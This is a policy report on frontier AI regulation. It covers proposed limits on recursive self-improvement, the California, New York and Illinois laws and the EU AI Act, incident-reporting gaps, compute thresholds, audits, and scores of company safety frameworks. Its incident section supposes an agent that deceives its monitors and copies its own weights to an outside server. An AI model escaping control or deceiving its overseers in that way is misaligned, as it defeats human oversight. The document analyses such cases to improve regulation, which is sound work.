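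Both companies became more specific on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

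A waiting period is much easier to check than the pace thresholds, because an inspector needs only the dates and a record of how the company used the model. It also limits the number of generations however fast the agents work. Even if building a successor took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would allow 26 generations a year.

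The rule would need a good definition of a new model. Otherwise a company could update the same model every week without ever triggering the rule, or save up its improvements and make each generation a bigger step.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability limits that companies could exceed only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains have been large, so a company could improve its models greatly without approaching the perplexity limit. The proposal also leaves open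 who would enforce the limits.

### Too late, or too restrictive

Some critics think these limits come too late. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. The company is therefore working towards something close to, but just short of, the superhuman research scientist that would require it to halt. Pachocki wrote in an essay for OpenAI that he strongly expects the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI), and called for "extreme caution".

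Others want a ban. Democratic Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's proposals by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban on the finished system would still need an earlier test to determine when companies must stop, and that test would face the same measurement problems. Amodei rejects a pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

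The opposite worry is that limits would stop ordinary, useful work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Mint that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He says attempts to have models improve AI themselves have produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. If he is right about what comes next, a rule against using AI to help build AI would ban a normal programming tool to prevent something that may not happen. This objection is strong against a rule triggered by any use of AI in research, but weak against Anthropic's twofold threshold, which minor gains would never reach.

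Automated research could also make AI safer. Lehane wants supervised AI researchers to make each generation easier to control as well as more capable. A 90-day wait might keep the best available model out of that work when its developers most need to understand it. Legislators could exempt safety research, but a better way to train an obedient successor may also be a better way to train a capable one. Someone would have to decide which experiments qualified for the exemption, and the company's own staff would usually know the most about them.

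## Meeting legal duties and outside checks

When the first frontier safety frameworks came out in 2023, a company that broke its own framework faced little more than criticism. California now requires the largest developers to write a framework and follow it, New York and Illinois will soon do the same, and the European Union imposes similar duties. These laws let each company decide most of what goes in its framework.

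### How company policies became law

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters as well as on developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank that runs to June 2026, the shutdown rule was one of the bill's most controversial parts, and the newer state bills left it out.

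Newsom then commissioned a report that stressed transparency, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes the legislature's reasoning that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore makes an existing practice compulsory.

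An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but legislators dropped both provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which copies most of the same text but also requires an outside audit.

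The EU started with legislation, the AI Act of 2024. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice spells out these broad duties in detail for companies that sign it.

CSIS thinks the rules are similar because the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape them all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the EU Code's measures on technical risk. Company influence also helps explain why the stricter proposals failed. Developers that already had a framework had to change little to comply, so the laws should matter most to large developers that had none.

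### What each law requires

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 10²⁵ operations or more, or any model that the EU's AI Office designates | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue at which the fullest duties begin | None | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
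| What the company publishes | A summary of its framework | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same as in California | The same, plus an audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
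| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

The EU penalties and dates come from the Act as legislators passed it in 2024. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum penalty for each violation equals 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

A company that wants to comply with the state laws has to take these steps, roughly in order:

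1. Work out whether the law covers it. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and the revenue test includes affiliated companies.
2. Register, if it is a large developer. New York requires registration every two years and Illinois every year, and both can charge $1,000 for each day that a company is late. California has no register.
3. Write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, among them capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessors, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The company must review it every year.
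4. Publish a report no later than the release of each new or substantially changed model. Every frontier developer must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played.
5. Send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California a large developer can choose another reasonable schedule for itself, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.
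6. Report critical safety incidents on time.
7. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must say what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

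New York has made the most recent preparations. On 10 November 2026 it opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the scheme. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

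Some New York lawmakers have proposed a stricter bill, "RAISE Act 2.0", which has not become law. It would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research done by AI, which could supply some of the measurements needed for limits on self-improvement.

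The federal government might override the state laws. A December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended replacing them with a national law that has light requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version dates from September 2025, also treats loss of control as a risk, but it is guidance and sets no penalties of its own.

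### Escapes that nobody has to report

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

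A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an agent copies its weights to a rented server without permission and runs there for a month, but injures nobody and does little damage. The first three definitions don't apply, so the company must report the escape only if the agent deceived it and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the agent copied itself openly because nobody was watching, the company probably wouldn't have to report it.

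This is a serious gap for AI self-replication, because an escape that harms no one is the warning regulators would most want. Legislators could close it by adding a fifth kind of incident, the unauthorised copying of a frontier model to computers outside the developer's control, even if no one is hurt. The EU's rules come closer because they count a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident in its own right.

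A company does not have to report deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception might not apply if an agent deceived its monitors during a test of hacking ability, because the testers designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

The deadlines also differ. Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a company's staff see logs showing that an agent deceived its monitors and sent its own weights to an outside server. If they judge that this meets the fourth definition, the company must tell New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday 4 March. If the EU's Code applies and its five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach starts at the same moment, that limit ends on 6 March. California's limit ends on 16 March.

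In New York and Illinois the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. In California the reporting period begins when the company discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the start date.

### A company bound by its own words

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" capability thresholds, safeguards and other subjects, but sets no threshold or minimum safeguard itself. A developer that departs from its own description breaks the law and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois adopted the same design.

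This design makes sense because methods for testing models change faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and developers know more about their own models than the state does. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the law as a way to start with structured transparency and gather the evidence that later regulation will need. The design also addresses an old weakness of voluntary policies, because a company can no longer publish a promise and ignore it without legal consequences.

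A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose one company writes that outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks before release, and another writes that it may seek outside advice where appropriate. If both release a model after one week of outside testing, only the first has violated the law. The second could have skipped the testing and still complied. A lawyer protecting the first company would therefore advise it to copy the second company's wording.

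However, customers and employees may expect specific promises, and the ban on misleading statements limits how much a company can exaggerate the strictness of its practice. New York's wording is also somewhat stronger. The final text from the New York State Senate requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, so the state could argue that a vague framework does not comply. DIGIT can issue rules to implement the Act, and these could explain how much detail is enough.

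The rule on amendments is weaker. A company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It could apparently loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The report released with the model would have to summarise the steps the company took under its framework, which might reveal the change sooner. A rule requiring advance notice, like NIH's for DNA research, would prevent this.

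A legislature could keep the flexible design and still get clearer commitments by requiring every framework to state, for each threshold, what evidence would show that a model has crossed it and what the company must then do. The company would still choose both, but an auditor or a court could tell whether it had followed its framework.

### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI has also kept its earlier Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law.

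Keeping the two documents separate lets OpenAI experiment with its own policy without creating a new legal duty each time. OpenAI can also commit to less in the document written for regulators. For hacking, that document's third tier has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but the document lacks the separate rule that development must halt at that level. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it allows a model with acceptable risk to be approved for further development.

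Under the legal document, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts. Because this wording allows consultation but doesn't require it, it would be hard to show that a company had violated it.

The division might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices. California's attorney general could argue that both are binding, though OpenAI would reply that it has clearly named the one it offers for legal purposes.

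The law has broadened OpenAI's commitments in one respect. SB 53 and the EU Code both cover loss of control, so the legal document has three tiers for it. A model in the highest tier can avoid detection while carrying out long plans, and can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That is close to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Still, a document that OpenAI must follow now covers a danger that the company had moved out of its tracked categories.

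Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Readers therefore have to read two documents to learn what either company has promised, and check which one contains the promise.

### A small model below the thresholds

All these laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations used in training is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

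Take a model with 26 billion parameters, the size that Anthropic's researchers ran across 15 television boxes, and assume that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (26 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The result is less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ and about one forty-third of the states' threshold of 10²⁶. The assumed number of tokens would have to be far too low to change this, because the developer would need about 64 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 640 trillion to exceed the states'.

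Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the total further. If this one used 4 billion per token, training would take about 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

Either figure exceeds a lower EU threshold of 10²³, above which a developer must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy, according to CSIS. The Act excuses many open-source models from most of the documentation, and neither duty requires a test for replication. The model would face the EU's stricter duties only if the AI Office designated it as a systemic risk, which the Act allows for models below 10²⁵.

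The American states have no such power. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less well-resourced developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators removed this requirement. They acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller models might be dangerous in the future and that this might require further legislation. Newsom had similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that its focus on large and expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

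A small model faces few extra requirements under SB 53 if it comes from a very large company. The company's framework applies to its frontier models, so it need not mention a 26-billion-parameter one. The company is encouraged but not required to report incidents involving smaller models. California's whistleblower rules are the exception, because they cover dangers from foundation models of any size. They protect only employees of frontier developers, so someone at a company that makes only small models would not be covered.

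The laws also do not clearly cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. This can give the small model abilities that would otherwise require far more computation. A draft of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but the final version does not.

So a rule on replication that borrowed the states' threshold would miss the models most likely to run on cheap devices. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ would cover them, but it would also cover a great many models that can't replicate, and better training methods would soon let models below that threshold replicate too. A drafter could use the lower threshold only to require a standard replication test, and impose stronger duties if the test showed that a model could replicate. Developers would have to run the test before publishing a model's weights because nobody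 can recall them afterwards.

Even for large models, outsiders can't easily tell who is covered. Using estimates from Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. New York expects Anthropic to register, although none of the three is Anthropic's. The estimates may be too low or out of date, and the companies don't have to publish the true figures. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets them.

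### Who pays, who sees and who may publish

An outside check is more useful if the checker doesn't depend on the company for money, can see the evidence, and can publish its findings. No current arrangement clearly meets all three conditions.

| Check | Who pays | What the checker can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The developer, with redactions |
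| CAISI, the US government's testing centre | The federal government | Models before release, by agreement with the company | Not fixed by statute |
| New York's evaluation centre at Binghamton | Donors and public funds | Frameworks; the RAISE Act gives it no right to demand a model | Not fixed by the Act |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Not fixed by law | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the company agrees to |
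| Whistleblowers | Nobody; the employee takes the risk | Whatever their job lets them see | Nobody; the protection covers reports to officials and inside the company |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest, requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models and must explain any material departure from the rules.

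The developer can still make the auditor's work harder by restricting note-taking and copying, and by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The Act gives the state a right to see the report "with redactions", so regulators may know little more than the public does. The Act gives an auditor who finds something alarming no clear right to announce it.

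The auditor decides only whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The Act does not ask the auditor to judge whether that framework is good enough, so a company with a vague one could pass easily. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that few firms have both experience of formal audits and expertise in AI safety. A small pool of auditors who depend on a handful of large clients may be reluctant to fail one.

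The EU Code asks signatories to have outsiders evaluate the model itself, which is a more direct check. A company is exempt if it can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe, or that it could not find suitable experts. Companies complained that even this went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The second exemption is reasonable while experts are scarce, but a company might also fail to find any because it offered poor terms.

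Government institutes do not rely on payment from the companies whose models they test. CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a wider scheme for such access. The White House had considered a compulsory review, but this scheme is also voluntary. The UK AISI has published results from its own replication tests. Because access is voluntary, a company that dislikes a tester's findings could give it less access next time.

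New York's centre at Binghamton University has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. This combination is promising because reviewers could compare a framework with test results, but the centre will need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

Evaluators embedded in a company could see things an annual auditor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly dropped or a warning that managers overruled. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, but a pledge leaves each company free to choose them and limit what they see. The right to publish without the company's approval matters most, because evaluators who can report only to the company are much like consultants.

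Whistleblowers already have full access to whatever their work involves. In California, a large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed an escape would have to rely on general employment law. Illinois protects the same group, but its Act lacks California's rule on proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

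The public will see little of what the states receive. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records laws. California must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because so few companies are covered, officials may have to omit most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them. States can share more among themselves. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that they use a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

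The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. But if a company falsely claimed to follow the accord, and the claim misled people about how it managed catastrophic risk, California could seek a penalty under SB 53.

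## Scoring frameworks and commitments

A study of safety rules can measure four different things. Take a company's promise to limit who can reach its model weights. A study could look at:

- what the company promises, such as a line in its framework that only staff who need the weights will have access;
- what it discloses, such as a report that 40 employees have access;
- what it does, which an auditor might check in the access logs;
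- whether the danger falls, meaning that thieves are less likely to get the weights than if the company had never made the promise.

Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the next. A company can promise strict limits and ignore them, or restrict access carefully without telling anyone. Even full compliance might not reduce the danger if thieves can get access another way.

Most of the evidence concerns promises and disclosures, because outsiders can read them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades what twelve companies promise, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces how those promises changed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores what sixteen companies had disclosed. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) combines promises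 and disclosures with some evidence of conduct, such as released models' scores on safety benchmarks. The only experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), is older and concerns software developers in general. It asked people what they would do, as a substitute for observing what they did.

None of these studies measured whether the danger fell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks uncertain and notes that outside checks of compliance are still limited, with no standardised external audits.

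### What a top score of 34 per cent means

Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it covers it partly, with few details, 50 if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100 if nothing could reasonably be added. The overall score is a weighted average.

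| Area | Median of 12 companies | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows the score for an imaginary company that copied the highest-scoring provision on each criterion from the other frameworks. OpenAI scored 33 per cent overall, just behind Anthropic, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent.

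The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the total, because two companies with the same total could need very different advice. A company could score about 33 per cent by writing two-thirds of a framework to a middling standard and leaving out the rest, or by writing a third of one perfectly. Anthropic's 34 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it prevents a third of the danger, or even that it does a third of what it should.

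Scores across the industry were among the lowest in three areas. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control, which would include an escaped self-replicator, was 6 per cent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Cohere left out self-replication, saying that studies of it lacked mature methods.

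All twelve also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. This promise would be easy to make, and keeping it would require no new science.

Some of these scores are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that no company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, but Meta has since published its illustrative refusal rates of 80 and 40 per cent. They also assessed Anthropic's policy when it still had the unconditional promise to pause, so the current version might score lower on that criterion.

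### Promises that change between scores

Zhu points out that every earlier assessment scored frameworks at one moment. Zhu's study instead measured changes between versions, covering 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counts as material if it alters, for example, who must act, how strong the duty is or what triggers it. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

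For 64 per cent of the material changes, the company's account either omitted the change or did not make its direction or substance clear. It omitted 30 per cent of the changes. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to announce 70 per cent of the weakenings clearly, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family made the first judgement on all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. No second person coded the changes independently. The coding rules also favour finding weakenings, because they count a change that loosened a commitment in one respect but tightened it in another as a weakening. The exact percentages could therefore differ if other people repeated the work.

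The practical lesson, that marked-up copies show changes that summaries can miss, is more reliable than the percentages. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its recent revisions, which show every change in the text. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five, but a reader who had only the written summaries would have missed two of them or been unsure what had changed. A drafter can require a marked-up copy with almost no extra work.

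### From 30 indicators to one number

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content, but the document didn't define what would count as keeping them.

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company 1 or 0 on each one. They used only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points, or 83 per cent, and Apple lowest with 4, or 13 per cent. The average score was 53 per cent.

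Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The average is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 23 per cent in its results. The difference matches an inconsistency in Palantir's score for weight security, which is zero in the text and three out of three in a table. The sixteen companies have a total of 8 out of 48 possible points (17 per cent) if Palantir scored zero, and 11 (23 per cent) if it scored three.

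Both figures are low, but they are weak evidence that the weights were easy to steal. Companies have a good reason not to publish details of their defences, and some of the sixteen mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

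The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is misleading for the opposite reason. Many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce images or sound. The same fault would let a sunscreen maker do well on the Foresight Institute's scorecard for replicators. A company with no image or sound models and 13 points out of 30 would score 43 per cent. Without the four labelling indicators, it would have 9 out of 26, or 35 per cent.

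One indicator deals partly with self-replication. It covers the companies' promise that their testing would give significant attention to five kinds of risk, including "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves". Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. But a company had to cover all five risks to earn it, so one that tested thoroughly for replication but neglected social bias would score the same as one that tested for nothing. Counting the companies that test for replication would require scoring it separately.

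Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41 per cent. This doesn't show that joining the forum or signing early made companies behave better, since the larger developers may already have been doing most of these things. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 for comparison, and they suspect that the first companies to sign already had practices that fitted the commitments.

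### How Meta earned a point for protecting children

One indicator shows what the totals leave out. In the seventh commitment, the companies agreed "generally" to several things, including protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no question about whether the company takes steps to protect children.

They then looked through Meta's publications and found partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that work against child abuse. They awarded the point for these partnerships even though they knew that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

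The point accounted for 3.3 percentage points of Meta's total of 67 per cent. The total alone doesn't show that it includes a step towards protecting children but leaves out a practice that may put them at risk. The encryption also protects users' privacy, which the same commitment includes, and a yes-or-no score can't reflect that trade-off.

Meta would have scored zero if it had formed the same partnerships without publishing anything about them. Apple scored zero on this indicator, which under the scoring rules could mean either that its documents fell short or that the search found none. Neither would show that Apple failed to protect children. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. They argue that companies that make such prominent pledges should show how they keep them, and that judging companies by their own publications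 is fair because each company controls what it publishes.

The scoring also took a good deal of judgement. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (76 per cent). They would have agreed on roughly half if each had awarded points at random about 53 per cent of the time. They discussed every disagreement with their co-authors before settling the final score.

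### Seven judges and a grade from A to F

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside judges then graded each company in six areas. The judges were the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode.

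| Company | Overall | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans, research and monitoring aimed at keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

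The Future of Life Institute concludes that companies are publishing fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. It was unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without company leaders' agreement. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

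This agrees with Stelling and colleagues on the main faults, though the two assessments are not fully independent, since the Institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same headings as SaferAI's four areas. The marks still look very different. The judges gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34 per cent. The judges graded a later version and had no fixed list of points to add up.

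Each judge could decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the Institute published only the averages. A grade of C could therefore mean that all seven judges thought a company mediocre, or that some thought it good and others thought it terrible. Readers could distinguish these cases if the Institute published the spread of grades without the judges' names.

The grades for frameworks also reflect factors outside the frameworks. Z.ai had not published one but received a D-, which the Institute says largely reflects Chinese regulation. Counting regulation is reasonable for judging how safely a company is likely to behave, but it makes the grade a poor guide to what the company itself has promised.

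### Objections to scoring

Critics can fairly question scoring AI companies against the practices of airlines and nuclear plants. Those industries learned from decades of accidents, and some of their methods may not suit software that changes every few months. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that AI may need practices that don't exist yet. But they argue that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, and that a company could score three times the median just by copying its peers.

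The comparison with peers is the better reply, because every provision behind the 54 per cent already appears in some AI company's framework. It works best for governance, since banks have long had risk officers and board committees and nothing about AI prevents a company from appointing them. It works less well for measuring risk, where the best provisions combined reach only 39 per cent and the methods may still need to be invented. The 54 per cent also depends partly on companies outside the five leading developers, which supplied the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria and may find it easy to promise precautions they don't expect to need.

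Another objection is that scores reward paperwork. Amazon got the highest mark for describing how it secures its model weights, 74 per cent, because it wrote nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI got 40 per cent, but nobody outside these companies knows whose weights are hardest to steal. xAI scored 75 per cent for its promises to publish information about risk, although it had released Grok 4 without the report that its framework called for.

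Stelling and colleagues admit that they can't tell when nobody follows a well-written policy. They defend rewarding detail because outsiders can hold a company to a detailed promise. Public scores also encourage companies to be precise, but California's fines for breaking a framework push them towards vagueness. It is unclear whether embarrassment over a low score can outweigh the risk of a fine.

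The scorers may also have a stake in the result. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third in SaferAI's own ranking. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which is a policy opinion, not a safety practice. If all areas counted equally, and all indicators within each area did too, these two indicators would make up about 3 per cent of the overall grade, too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI. But the judges set their own weights, so outsiders can't check how much the two indicators actually counted.

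SaferAI discloses its work for G42 and publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a sceptic can rescore G42 from the same text. This protects against bias better than a promise of neutrality would. Comparing rankings by different scorers is also a rough check. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute and the website AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit commitments, whereas the others also count research and published test results. A middle place in any one ranking therefore means little, but Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both SaferAI's ranking and the Institute's.

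### Whether reading a code changes decisions

To find out whether a written rule changes what people do, a researcher needs to compare people who have the rule with similar people who don't. Scores can't replace that comparison. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill made one using the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing.

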